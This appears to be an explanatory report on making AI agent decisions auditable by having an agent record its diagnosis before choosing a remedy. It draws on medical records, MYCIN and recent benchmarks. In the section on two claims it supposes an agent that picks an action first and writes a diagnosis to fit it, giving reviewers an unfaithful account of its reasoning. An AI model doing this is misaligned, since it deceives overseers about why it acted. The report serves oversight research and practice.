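# Separating diagnosis from remedy to make AI decisions auditable

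## What separating diagnosis from remedy means

To separate diagnosis from remedy, designers require a decision-making AI system to state its diagnosis of what is wrong, and the reasons for it, before it chooses what to do. This is meant to give overseers something to check besides the action itself. Many doctors have kept their notes in roughly this form since the 1970s, and one of the best-known early medical AI programs worked in the same order. The requirement now also matters for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks by operating other software, often with nobody watching each step.

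An agent might be looking after an online shop when, shortly after two in the afternoon, the payment page starts timing out. The agent can read the traffic graphs, the error logs and the list of recent releases (new versions of the shop's software). The cause could plausibly be either more customers than the servers can handle or a bug in the release that engineers put live at two o'clock. The agent can add capacity, roll back to the previous version or restart the payment service. It adds capacity, and a few minutes later the time-outs become rarer.

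Suppose the log records only the action. A reviewer who reads it the next morning can tell that the agent had permission to add servers, that the command ran, what the servers cost, and that the time-outs fell, but not why the agent thought more servers would help. She could go back to the graphs and work out what was wrong with the page herself, but she still wouldn't know what the agent thought was wrong with it. The drop in time-outs doesn't show that the agent had the cause right, either. If the new release slowly uses up memory, fresh servers will help for an hour and then fail in the same way.

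Now suppose the agent writes a diagnosis before the action: "Overload; requests have tripled since noon." The reviewer opens the traffic graph and finds it flat. This check takes a minute and requires no opinion about the best remedy, and she could have made it before the agent acted. Over a few months, she could also count how often the agent blames overload when traffic is normal, which she couldn't do from a list of actions alone.

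The *diagnosis* is the system's explicit statement of what is wrong and why, made before it chooses an action. "The payment page is timing out" describes only a symptom, because it doesn't give a cause. The *remedy* is the action the system chooses in response. Waiting, testing further and passing the case to a person all count as remedies, because they have consequences too. A *reviewer* is the person or separate system that checks a decision before or after it takes effect. *Auditability* is the extent to which a reviewer can establish from the system's records what it decided, why, and whether its reasons were sound.

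*Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the decision, which is separate from whether the reasoning is true. Suppose the agent correctly writes "faulty release" but restarts the service because it restarts everything first. Its diagnosis doesn't explain its decision, so the stated reasoning is unfaithful. An agent that wrongly believes there is an overload, says so, and adds servers for that reason has explained its decision faithfully, even though its diagnosis is wrong.

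### Two kinds of reasoning

Medicine has studied this division longer than computing has, and it treats diagnosis and remedy as different kinds of thinking. *Management Reasoning* (Cook, Durning and colleagues, 2019) describes diagnosis as mainly classification, in which the physician labels a pattern of symptoms, signs and test results. Given enough information, a physician can settle the label at a single point in time, and others can usually call it correct or incorrect. Management, the medical word for what this report calls the remedy, covers treatment, further tests, follow-up visits and the allocation of scarce resources. Several plans may be reasonable at once, and the physician has to negotiate one with the patient and keep adjusting it.

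For auditing a decision, the most useful part of the contrast is which factors may influence the diagnosis and which may influence the choice of management. Cook and colleagues hold that patient preferences, clinicians' attitudes and logistical constraints should not influence the diagnosis, but nearly always belong in the choice of management.

Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and their co-authors give a good example in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), the report of a randomised trial with 92 physicians. A scan of a hospital patient happens to show a two-centimetre nodule in the upper part of a lung. A nodule of that size in that place has a high chance of being cancer whoever the patient is, but the right next step depends on the patient. It might be an immediate biopsy for someone unlikely to come back, a scheduled outpatient biopsy where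 the health system can organise one reliably, a PET scan for someone reluctant to undergo an invasive procedure, or repeated imaging for someone with a limited life expectancy. Each of these plans is defensible, and someone who saw only the scan could not choose among them.

*Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task*, a study of how physicians take context into account, describes a harder case. A woman has poorly controlled diabetes, and all the biomedical evidence supports prescribing several insulin injections a day. But she lives alone, has little family support, and has arthritis so severe that she could not inject herself. Nobody disputes the diagnosis, but a physician who prescribed the textbook treatment would still have made a bad decision.

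An earlier account of the nodule trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, offers a little evidence that people can reliably separate diagnosis from management in practice. Two members of the team independently labelled each exam question as a diagnostic decision, a management decision or plain recall, and they agreed on every label. Listing the possible causes of the nodule counted as diagnosis, while naming the contextual factors that drive the next steps counted as management. This was an easy test because the two were labelling questions their own team had written, and real cases are messier. Ordering a scan, for example, is a management decision whose whole purpose is to improve the diagnosis. Scoring the management answers took more work. For each case, the team convened five people, most of them specialists or generalists from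 outside the study team, who refined a scoring sheet over several rounds and gave points for every answer they considered reasonable.

The same asymmetry holds for the payment page. A reviewer can check the diagnosis, that the two o'clock release contains a bug, against the facts. To judge whether the shop should roll it back, she must also know what the shop cares about, including how much it minds losing an hour of orders, and what else was happening that afternoon. If the log records only actions, she has to judge the remedy without being able to check the diagnosis first.

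### Weed's record and MYCIN

The medical note that separates diagnosis from remedy goes back to Lawrence Weed, an American physician who taught at Yale in the 1950s. According to *For Whom the Note Scrolls*, a history of the medical record in education, Weed was troubled by how haphazardly residents collected and recorded patient data, and thought the disorder damaged their thinking as well as their records. Progress notes at the time covered all of a patient's problems together. In a 1964 paper and in *Medical records that guide and teach* (1968), Weed proposed the problem-oriented medical record, which lists the patient's problems and has a separate entry for each.

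Each entry follows a template called SOAP. *Subjective* holds what the patient reports, and *objective* what the clinician measures or observes. *Assessment* is the diagnosis, or the list of candidate diagnoses, that the clinician draws from both. *Plan* is what happens next. The format spread quickly. *Problem-oriented documentation* reports that 73% of medical schools in the United States were teaching some form of Weed's system by 1973. In the mid-1970s, physicians were using problem-oriented records to audit one another's work, with separate marks for collecting the data, identifying the problem, forming the plan and carrying it out. The template is now also used to oversee AI. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), physicians reviewed SOAP notes that a Google system wrote.

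Around the time Weed's record was spreading, a Stanford group built the separation of diagnosis from remedy into a computer program called MYCIN. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from specialists, and it advised physicians on antibiotics. Its developers had reason to think that doctors were skipping the diagnosis. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, their account of the project's origins, cites a 1956 study of 87 general practitioners in which 67% gave antibiotics to every patient with an upper respiratory infection. Only 33% ever tried to distinguish viral infections, which antibiotics do not treat, from bacterial ones.

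It also cites a 1972 audit of a community hospital, where a panel of experts judged 66% of antibiotic treatments clearly irrational. Of the irrationally treated patients, 112 did need an antibiotic, but 62.5% of those received a drug that was inappropriate for their condition. The audit doesn't show whether their physicians misjudged the infection or judged it correctly and chose the wrong drug, and a record of prescriptions probably couldn't show this.

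MYCIN's developers broke the decision into four questions. Does the patient have an infection that needs treating? Which organism is causing it? Which drugs might work against that organism? Which of those drugs suits this patient? The first two questions make up the diagnosis, and the last two make up the remedy. A laboratory usually needed 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism for certain, and a very sick patient could not wait that long, so MYCIN's diagnosis was often a list of likely organisms. The program printed the list and then looked up drugs for each entry. For *Pseudomonas*, for example, it had sensitivity figures for five drugs, ranging from gentamicin, which worked against 96% of Stanford's samples, to sulfisoxazole, which worked against 64%. Then it checked its choices against the patient's allergies, age and other particulars, which sometimes meant asking the physician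 new questions after the diagnosis was finished.

Because the stages were separate, people could grade them separately. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes the first formal test, in which five infectious-disease specialists and trainees at Stanford reviewed 15 cases. At several points in the printouts, they were asked for their opinion on whether the patient needed treatment, which organisms mattered, what those organisms were, and which drugs to give. Overall approval was just under 75%, which encouraged the team but seemed low for a program meant to perform like an expert. A second study, with half its evaluators from outside Stanford, also found about 75% approval, which this time discouraged the team. A third study hid from the evaluators which advice came from the program, and Stanford faculty generally scored no better than 75% under the same criteria. This fits Cook and colleagues'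 view of management, since experts will mark down each other's plans when several are reasonable.

At first, MYCIN's separation of diagnosis from remedy made only the diagnosis auditable. Its diagnostic conclusions came from rules that the program could display on request, while ordinary program code chose the drugs and offered no explanation. A physician could therefore see the list of organisms and the final prescription, but not how one led to the other. In *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, Clancey explains that the developers had patched the drug-selection code so often that they were losing track of how any change would affect its output, so they started again. The new version ranked the drugs for each organism, proposed the combination with the fewest and best drugs, and tested each proposal for coverage, duplicate drug classes and risks to the patient. It recorded every step,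 which made the choice of drugs auditable too. A physician could now ask why the program had not suggested penicillin for a staphylococcus and learn that the organism was not definitely sensitive to it.

### Four outcomes

When the diagnosis and the remedy are recorded separately, each can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. In the table, the faulty release is the true cause of the time-outs.

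| Diagnosis | Remedy | What the agent does | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Blames the release and rolls it back. The time-outs stop. | Nothing |
| Right | Wrong | Blames the release but restarts the service, which comes back with the same bug. | The choice of action |
| Wrong | Right | Blames overload and rolls back because the old version needed less memory per customer. The bug goes too. | The diagnosis, behind a good result |
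| Wrong | Wrong | Blames overload and adds servers, all running the same bug. | The diagnosis, and possibly nothing else |

A reviewer who sees only actions and results can judge a decision only by whether it worked, so lucky successes are counted with earned ones. This is fairly common in medicine, where a broad antibiotic can cure an infection that the physician misidentified, and the patient's recovery then seems to confirm the diagnosis. The shop's agent would likewise get credit for its rollback and still hold its mistaken belief about overload in the next incident, when returning to the lighter old version may not fix the problem.

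Different failures can also look the same. One agent restarted a service it knew to be running bad code, and another added servers for an imaginary rush. Both left the page broken, but the first needs its choice of remedy corrected and the second needs its diagnosis corrected. Adding servers is a sensible response to overload, so an engineer who saw the failure and trained the second agent to add servers less often would damage the part of its decision-making that worked.

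"Right" has a looser meaning for remedies than for diagnoses. A remedy is right if it is one of the acceptable options given what the agent could have known, even if it fails. When the evidence is thin, a good diagnosis may be a list of possibilities. MYCIN's list of three likely organisms was a good diagnosis if it included the true one and the other two were reasonable to include. The table therefore simplifies most real incidents.

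### Two claims

The case for separating diagnosis from remedy rests on two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that the diagnosis *informs* the reviewer, who catches errors she would miss if she saw only the action. The second is that the diagnosis *constrains* the action, because once the system has committed to a diagnosis, that commitment limits what it does next.

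The agent that restarts everything first writes a diagnosis that informs the reviewer but doesn't constrain its own action. It studies the logs, writes "faulty release, live since two o'clock", and restarts the service, as it would have done whatever it had written. The diagnosis is still very useful to the reviewer, who learns what is wrong with the page and can quickly see that a restart won't fix it. A SOAP note can work the same way, because the template doesn't prevent a physician from deciding on an antibiotic first and filling in the assessment afterwards.

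In a worse form of that last possibility, an agent might choose an action first and then write a diagnosis to fit it, so that the two always match. The reviewer can still test the diagnosis against the traffic graph and will sometimes find that it is wrong. But the match is no evidence of how the agent decided, even though it looks like a sign of orderly reasoning.

A diagnosis can constrain the remedy without informing the reviewer. Suppose one program reads the logs and outputs a number from 1 to 40, and a second program receives only that number and looks up an action in a table. The action depends completely on the diagnosis. But if nobody has written down what 17 stands for, or if the reviewer can't see the logs behind it, she is no better off than if she had only the list of actions. A diagnosis in plain words doesn't guarantee much more. If it says "overload" and gives no figures,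 a busy reviewer can only accept it or investigate from scratch. Designers can deliberately make the remedy depend on the diagnosis, for example through factored cognition, which solves a task in small subtasks, each done and checked with limited context. But that dependence doesn't ensure that a person can check the result.

The medical cases suggest that the diagnosis should not fully determine the action. A rule that went straight from "poorly controlled diabetes" to "injections" would fail the woman with arthritis, and MYCIN would have been dangerous if it had ignored allergies once it identified the organism. The shop may also need to consider more than the diagnosis. Perhaps a rollback would corrupt the orders saved since two o'clock, and switching off one new feature is safer. The diagnosis should therefore only exclude actions that make no sense if it is true, and any other factors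 that affect the choice should be recorded next to it.

The two claims also need different experiments. One can test whether diagnoses inform reviewers by giving the diagnosis to some reviewers but not others and comparing the errors they catch. One can test whether a diagnosis constrains the action by changing the diagnosis, holding the rest of the case fixed, and checking whether the action changes. The agent with the restarting habit could do well in the experiment with reviewers but would fail the one with edited diagnoses. The two programs with their table of 40 numbers would get the opposite results.

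## Deciding what the diagnosis must contain

Designers have to decide what a diagnosis must contain, and in how much detail, for it to inform a reviewer or constrain an action. A diagnosis of "overload" is quick to write and check, but it may leave the agent's choice of remedy mostly open. A full account of the logs would narrow that choice further, but it would be too long for anyone to read.

### When a diagnosis settles the remedy

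A *sufficient diagnosis* contains enough to settle which actions are acceptable. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, give an exact condition for this. They wrote it for sets of factual questions about an agent's situation, which they used to find out whether models that read a situation correctly also act correctly, but it carries over to diagnoses. Take every case that shares a diagnosis and list the acceptable actions in each. The diagnosis is sufficient if at least one action appears on every list. If s₁ to sₙ are the cases and G(s) is the set of acceptable actions in case s, the condition is:

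G(s₁) ∩ G(s₂) ∩ … ∩ G(sₙ) ≠ ∅

An agent that relies only on the diagnosis can't tell which of these cases it faces, so it needs an action that is acceptable in all of them.

"Overload" fails this condition because it can describe two situations that have no acceptable action in common. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes 90 staged failures for agents that repair online services, and one of them could easily be mistaken for a rush of customers. The researchers set the services to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times, put the system under heavy load, and then briefly slowed the processors. Requests timed out and were retried all at once, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the processors had recovered. An online shop in the middle of a sale also has more requests than it can handle, so "overload" is true of both. The shop should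 add servers, and changing its retry settings would do nothing. In the staged failure, someone has to change the retry settings, because new servers would leave the fault in place. A diagnosis of "more customers" or "runaway retries" would have settled which remedy was needed, at least for this pair.

Checking incidents in pairs is not enough, as Li and colleagues point out. Suppose three incidents share the diagnosis "faulty release". In the first, a rollback would corrupt saved orders, but switching off the new feature or restarting the service every hour would work. In the second, the bug can't be switched off, so the shop must roll back or restart hourly. In the third, the bug fills the memory within minutes, so hourly restarts are useless, but a rollback or switching off the feature would work. Any two of these incidents have an acceptable action in common, but no single action works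 in all three.

Li and colleagues hold the goal, the rules and the rest of the context fixed when they apply the condition. The diagnosis therefore needs more detail only when cases differ in what is wrong, such as the source of the extra requests. If two patients with the same lung nodule need different plans because they want different things, a longer diagnosis wouldn't help.

If passing the case to a person counts as acceptable everywhere, every diagnosis is sufficient, even "something is wrong". Designers should therefore leave escalation out of the lists of acceptable actions when they test a diagnosis that the agent is meant to act on. Li and colleagues could test every case in small simulated worlds, but designers rarely can, and failing to find a counterexample in natural data doesn't prove that a diagnosis is sufficient. A shop that searches its old incidents for pairs with the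 same label and incompatible repairs will find some of its bad labels, but probably not all. Passing the test shows only that a diagnosis contains enough information to settle the action, and the agent may still ignore it.

Language models often give medical diagnoses that are too general to guide treatment. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds, and made them request test results one at a time. From the first round to the last, the share of plainly wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% to 11.6%, but the share of fully correct ones also fell, from 48.7% to 41.6%, because the final round required the genetic subtype and risk group on which treatment depends. Models would write only "AML" (acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-moving blood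 cancer). A reviewer who checked that label against the chart would find it correct, but an oncologist couldn't choose a treatment from it.

### Why the likeliest cause is not enough

If an agent names only the most likely cause, it can describe that cause precisely and still leave out something the remedy depends on. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed why with a short piece of algebra. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets it out in full.

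A physician must decide whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability p. There are four possible outcomes, each with a value:

- U₁: the patient has the disease and gets the treatment.
- U₂: the patient doesn't have it and gets the treatment anyway.
- U₃: the patient has it and goes untreated.
- U₄: the patient doesn't have it and goes untreated.

Treating has an expected value of pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂, and not treating has an expected value of pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄. Treating is better when the first sum is larger, which rearranges to:

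p(U₁ − U₃) > (1 − p)(U₄ − U₂)

The bracket on the left is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, B. The bracket on the right is the harm of treating someone who doesn't, H. So the physician should treat when pB > (1 − p)H, or:

p > H / (B + H)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, and it is one half when the two are equal. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Clinicians may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

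Suppose the payment page times out one afternoon. Traffic has risen by half since noon, and a new release went live at two o'clock. The agent puts the probability of overload at 0.7 and of a faulty release at 0.3. Rolling back would save the shop about $10,000 in orders (B) if the release is at fault, and would cost about $2,000 in disruption (H) if it isn't. The threshold is therefore 2/12, or about 0.17. The probability of a faulty release is above that, so the agent should roll back, even though overload is more than twice as likely. The expected saving is 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000, and the expected loss is 0.7 × $2,000 = $1,400.

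This calculation compares rolling back only with leaving the new release live. Adding servers is a separate decision with its own benefit and harm, and the agent can do both. If it could do only one, it would have to calculate the expected gain from each. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* treats Pauker and Kassirer's rule as a simple case of a general method: assigning a loss to every combination of patient state and action, weighting the losses by the probabilities of the states, and choosing the action with the lowest total. An agent choosing among rival remedies when there are several possible causes needs that longer calculation.

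The threshold also shows that "overload is the most likely cause" is an insufficient diagnosis. It is true whether the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.95 and 0.05, but rolling back is right only in the first case. The agent therefore also has to give the probability of the less likely cause. A rough estimate is enough, since any figure well above 0.17 leads to the same action.

Djulbegovic and colleagues note that clinicians haven't used the rule much, partly because its thresholds often looked implausibly far from what doctors do. They also warn against applying it where the "disease" is the very event that treatment should prevent, such as another blood clot, because this counts the event twice, once in the probability of disease and once in the benefit of treatment. An agent that wrote "imminent outage" as its diagnosis would make the same mistake. It needs the probability of a cause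 of the outage.

### What the remedy needs besides the diagnosis

No log contains B and H, because they depend on the shop's preferences about losing orders and about disruption. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for preferences by multiplying the harm of treatment by a number representing how heavily the patient weighs that harm against the disease. In their version, a patient who minds the harm twice as much requires twice the probability before accepting treatment.

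*Contraindications* are facts that make an otherwise suitable remedy dangerous, like the allergies that MYCIN checked for. If a rollback would corrupt the orders saved since two o'clock, H might be 30 instead of 2. The threshold would then rise to 0.75, and the same diagnosis would be a reason to leave the release alone. *Reversibility* also affects the threshold. Overwritten orders may be lost permanently, but the shop can remove extra servers in a minute, so adding them needlessly does little harm and a weak suspicion of overload is enough to justify it.

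*Authority* works better as a condition that an action passes or fails than as a term in the sum. If the agent has no permission to roll back a release, a large expected benefit doesn't change that.

In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) build a similar framework for language models that advise industrial plant operators. They describe a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor but then recommends an action that relies on a suspect flow meter, breaks a procedure, or comes too late. To catch such cases, they put each recommendation into an *action record* with eight kinds of entry: the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence with its sources, the checks already made, the system's authority, its confidence, how to reverse the action or recover from it, and the information an auditor needs to trace it all.

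The record then has to pass five gates. It must be complete and well formed. Its evidence must be valid and current. It must address the hazard that matters or refer the decision to someone else. The action must be one that this system may take, in this state of the plant, under the current procedure. Rules or a simulation must show that the consequences stay within safe limits over a set period. A record that fails any gate gets no overall score, so an excellent explanation can't make up for missing permission. Records that pass all five are then compared on usefulness, and a calculation with B and H would belong at this stage.

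A system has one of three levels of authority: advising only, proposing corrections for a person to approve, or working autonomously within set limits. Its authority can shrink during an incident, for example when sensors become unreliable, but an argument generated by the model is not grounds for expanding it.

ADMITBench is useful as a checklist, but it is not evidence that such gates help. Two of its four authors work for the company Refiant, and the other two are at Imperial College London. The same team wrote both plant profiles that come with it, and their white paper reports no results for any model. They acknowledge that passing the gates does not certify a model or a plant as safe.

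### Acting without a full diagnosis

Misra and colleagues call it "safe containment" when a system with an incomplete or even mistaken diagnosis responds by holding, checking or handing over as the situation requires. In one of their test cases, set in a distillation column, the system lacks the authority to make the direct fix, so the only acceptable answer is to escalate. The system only needs to understand the hazard well enough to justify escalating, even if it hasn't found the root cause.

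The sufficiency condition helps explain when an agent can act early. If one action is acceptable under every cause still on its list, the agent can take it without knowing the true cause. MYCIN did this when it proposed a combination of drugs that covered all the likely organisms. Engineers do this too. *Diviner* (2026), which describes an agent that investigates failures in large recommendation systems, notes that some incidents end when responders revert a change or shift traffic elsewhere.

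When no action covers the remaining causes, the agent may do better to run a test that would tell them apart. Pauker and Kassirer extended their rule to this situation. The physician withholds treatment below a lower threshold, treats without testing above an upper one, and tests first in between. Similarly, *Diviner* holds that an agent that can't identify the exact cause should still return a useful direction or the next test that would distinguish the candidates.

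For the payment page, a perfect test would spare the shop a needless rollback seven times in ten, which saves $1,400 on average. Waiting for the result loses money only if the release is at fault, which happens three times in ten. So the agent should wait if the delay would cost less than about $4,700 when the release is at fault (1,400 divided by 0.3). If the test takes 20 minutes and the faulty page loses $300 a minute, the delay would cost $6,000, so the agent should roll back at once.

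An agent should escalate when it lacks the authority to act, or when the possible causes call for incompatible actions and no practical test can distinguish them. An agent that escalated everything would never exceed its authority, but it would leave the page broken until someone responded.

Knowing when to wait is a separate skill from knowing how confident to be. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes high confidence in a wrong diagnosis from failure to recognise when to ask or abstain. A model can have low confidence and answer anyway if its training favours responsiveness. A reviewer therefore can't infer from a low probability that the agent considered waiting, so the agent should record its choice to act or wait separately.

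### Short lists and early answers

All this requires a model to list plausible causes and avoid closing the list too early. Models are worse at both than at naming a single cause.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published medical cases, presented in stages. The questions covered the *differential diagnosis* (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), which tests to order, the final diagnosis, and management. The models did best on the final diagnosis, which they got right more than 90% of the time, according to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*. Their failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

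Rao and colleagues devised a score called PrIME-LLM to keep a good average from hiding such a weakness. They plot a model's accuracy in five categories as the corners of a pentagon, then divide the pentagon's area by the area of the pentagon for perfect accuracy. The models' plain accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, while their PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4.

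The 80% figure probably overstates how bad the lists were. A model failed a question unless it included every correct condition and left out every wrong one, so a list with one omission counted the same as a useless list. In the study's statistical model of question-level accuracy, differential diagnosis scored about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis, a real but much smaller gap. The final diagnosis question was also easier in one respect, because it came after the test results. The researchers left optional reasoning modes off, the cases were public and may have been in the training data, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

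The same weakness appears in the blood-cancer study, which used different cases and scoring. Braitsch and colleagues found that weighing alternatives was the weakest skill of all 32 models, averaging 43.6% against 66.6% for the diagnosis itself. The models also obtained less of the available information in the last round, 26% compared with about 57% in each of the first two, and some asked for only one or two items before answering. A reviewer would have had trouble noticing these problems from the models' written reasoning. Where the researchers could read that reasoning in full, 91% of the samples met a standard for high-quality clinical reasoning, although the best model scored only 68% overall.

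*Premature commitment* means settling on a diagnosis before the evidence supports it. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured when models do this. They split 1,050 published case reports into single observations and showed them to the model one at a time. After each observation, the model had to wait or submit one of ten named diagnoses, and submitting ended the case. Three other models had marked the point where the evidence left only one candidate, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the nine models tested, answered before that point in 99.1% of cases.

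Most of the larger models answered early much less often, but extra reasoning undid the improvement. When Feng and colleagues switched on thinking mode in seven models, all seven answered early in at least 94% of cases. For Qwen3.8-27B, early answers rose from 36.6% to 94.1%, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 36.8%. The models mostly had the knowledge they needed, since blocking early answers raised accuracy on the affected cases by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

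This experiment measures early labelling, not early action. The models could submit one diagnosis or none, but not a list with probabilities. The payment agent is right to roll back while overload is still the likelier cause, but recording either "overload" or "faulty release" as an established cause would be a mistake.

Studies in other settings find the same tendency. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) attributes most of the accuracy that models lose in longer consultations to premature commitment, and finds that asking the diagnostic question later recovers nearly all of that loss. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five leading models health questions that lacked necessary context. The models answered inappropriately 5% to 36% of the time when the question contained signs of urgency, and 73% to 96% of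 the time when it sounded harmless. An agent may therefore be least likely to stop and ask when an incident looks routine.

A model that has committed to a diagnosis often sticks with it. In the blood-cancer study, 212 of the 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete were still wrong or incomplete in the last round. When models did change their diagnoses in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, corrections outnumbered new errors by up to 10.6 to one. Together, these results suggest that models revise too rarely and that designers should prompt them to revise.

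Requiring a diagnosis before the remedy may push the agent to answer too early. Agents in SREGym submit a written diagnosis and then complete the repair, and Clark and colleagues describe how a premature diagnosis can misdirect the repair that follows. The agent should be free to write "not yet known", and to revise its diagnosis later without deleting the earlier version.

Some models already wait too long, so telling them to wait is not a complete answer. In Feng and colleagues' set-up, Claude Opus 4.8 never answered 59.8% of the cases. Adding a separate check helped. One call to the model proposes a diagnosis, another reviews whether the evidence favours it over its rivals, and a program confirms that every quotation matches the patient's record word for word. With this arrangement, accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points across five models, and Claude left only 8.4% of cases unanswered.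 The checking accounts for only part of the improvement, because the system also gave the model reference notes on how to tell similar diseases apart, and removing those notes reduced accuracy more than removing the reviewing call did.

### Free text, fixed fields or probabilities

The agent can write its diagnosis as prose, fill in a form, or assign probabilities to a list of named causes. Each format helps with a different problem.

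A diagnosis written in prose can describe a fault that nobody foresaw. Clark and colleagues chose prose for SREGym because earlier tests had required agents to match predefined labels exactly. Those labels were ambiguous and overlapped, so agents that had found the fault lost marks for naming it differently. In SREGym, a model judges each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether it identifies the right component, describes the fault concretely, and gets the extent of the damage right. The model agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

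But prose makes omissions easy. *Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) tested a model on sudden hearing loss, where a clinical protocol requires it to distinguish between two conditions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised correct handling of one condition from 1.6% to 58.9% but lowered it for the other from 54.5% to 25.1%. When rules enforced the protocol's required steps as the model wrote, the figures rose to 77.9% and 83.5%. This was one narrow task built from templates, but it fits the general worry that a fluent paragraph can leave out a crucial distinction.

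A standard form makes it easier to see what a diagnosis is missing. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) presents one for failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Several agents each investigate an incident and submit possible causes, and a program rejects any submission that doesn't fit the form. The form requires a cause that evidence could prove false, the evidence for and against it with sources, predictions, and open questions. The system also separates the symptom from the reporter's opinion. If the ticket contains a theory about the cause, only one agent sees it, so that it can't sway the others. In one incident, a single agent used for comparison followed a misleading theory from the ticket. In another, only the agent that saw the reporter's theory produced a fully correct explanation.

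On 12 past incidents, this system located the faulty file 10 times and the single agent 8 times. The system typically cost $8.69 and the single agent $0.94. The difference in accuracy is small, and many things besides the form could account for it. Experts also disagreed about the system's explanations. One accepted at least one of its top three in nine cases, and another did so in only four. A complete form therefore gives reviewers specific claims to assess, but they may still disagree about them.

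The treatment threshold requires probabilities, but models are often bad at estimating them. The usual measure is *calibration error*, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Among the seven models that Feng and colleagues measured, it ranged from 31% to 78% without thinking mode and was higher with thinking mode in every case. The fast decision models that Li and colleagues tested had lower errors, between 2.6% and 26.6%. An error of 15 points could turn the payment agent's 0.3 into 0.15 and reverse its decision. Instead of using their agents' own confidence, Seegers and colleagues have a separate model compare the possible causes on five qualities, such as how much each one explains. A fixed formula then combines its ratings with the number of agents that reached the same cause.

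A list of named causes also needs an entry for "anything else", in case the true cause isn't listed. Handler and colleagues removed the correct option from 250 exam questions and told the models they could decline to answer. The models still picked one of the remaining options between 55% and 81% of the time. A prompt that stressed caution reduced the average from about 70% to 48%. If an agent leaves "anything else" near zero, that is therefore only weak evidence that the true cause is on the list.

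It makes sense to combine the three by using a form for the overall structure, a sentence of prose for each cause, and rough probabilities based on past incidents where possible rather than on the model's own confidence.

### A record for the payment page

The *diagnosis record* stores the diagnosis with its evidence, alternatives and uncertainty, in a form that a reviewer can check. The example below uses the figures from the mixed afternoon. Its main fields follow the form that Seegers and colleagues use, and each piece of evidence has a source that the reviewer can open. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models that diagnose cloud failures, marks a model down for fixation if it goes straight to a definite cause with fewer than two reasonable alternatives. The record passes this test by splitting "overload" into customers and retries. The probabilities come from the shop's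 last 40 incidents in which traffic rose and a release went live on the same afternoon.

| Diagnosis record | Entry at 14:15, before any action |
|---|---|
| Symptom | The payment page has been timing out since 14:06. |
| Possible causes | More customers than the servers can handle: 0.7 (28 of 40 past incidents). Memory leak in the 14:00 release: 0.3 (11 of 40). Runaway retries or anything else: under 0.05 (1 of 40). Figures rounded. |
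| Evidence for more customers | Requests are up by half since noon (traffic graph, 12:00 to 14:15). |
| Evidence against more customers | A busier afternoon last month caused no time-outs (traffic graph, 9 November). |
| Evidence for a leak | Memory use has climbed since 14:02 (server metrics). |
| Evidence against a leak | The release passed its overnight memory test (test log). |
| Prediction | If the release leaks, memory use will stop climbing after a rollback, even if traffic stays high. |
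| Not yet known | Whether the old version would use less memory under today's traffic. Running it on one server would answer this in 20 minutes. |
| Next revision | 14:30, or earlier if the prediction fails. This version stays on file. |

The other factors and the remedy go in a separate part, which the agent fills in afterwards.

| Choice of remedy | Entry at 14:17 |
|---|---|
| Authority | The agent may roll back any release less than a day old without approval. |
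| Contraindications | None found. The release did not change how the shop saves orders (release notes). |
| Reversibility | Engineers can put the release live again in five minutes. |
| Preferences | The shop values a rollback at $10,000 if the release is at fault and puts its cost at $2,000 if not. The threshold is 0.17. |
| Reason for not waiting | The 20-minute test would cost $6,000 in lost orders if the release is at fault, and the limit is about $4,700. |
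| Remedy | Roll back now, because 0.3 is above 0.17. Add two servers as well, because more customers remain the likelier cause. |

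## Counting correct diagnoses that end in wrong actions

Once the shop has a few months of diagnosis records, a reviewer can run a simple check on the agent. She grades every diagnosis, grades every remedy separately, and counts how often each combination of right and wrong occurs. Suppose she does this for 200 incidents:

| | Remedy right | Remedy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | 136 | 24 |
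| Diagnosis wrong | 24 | 16 |

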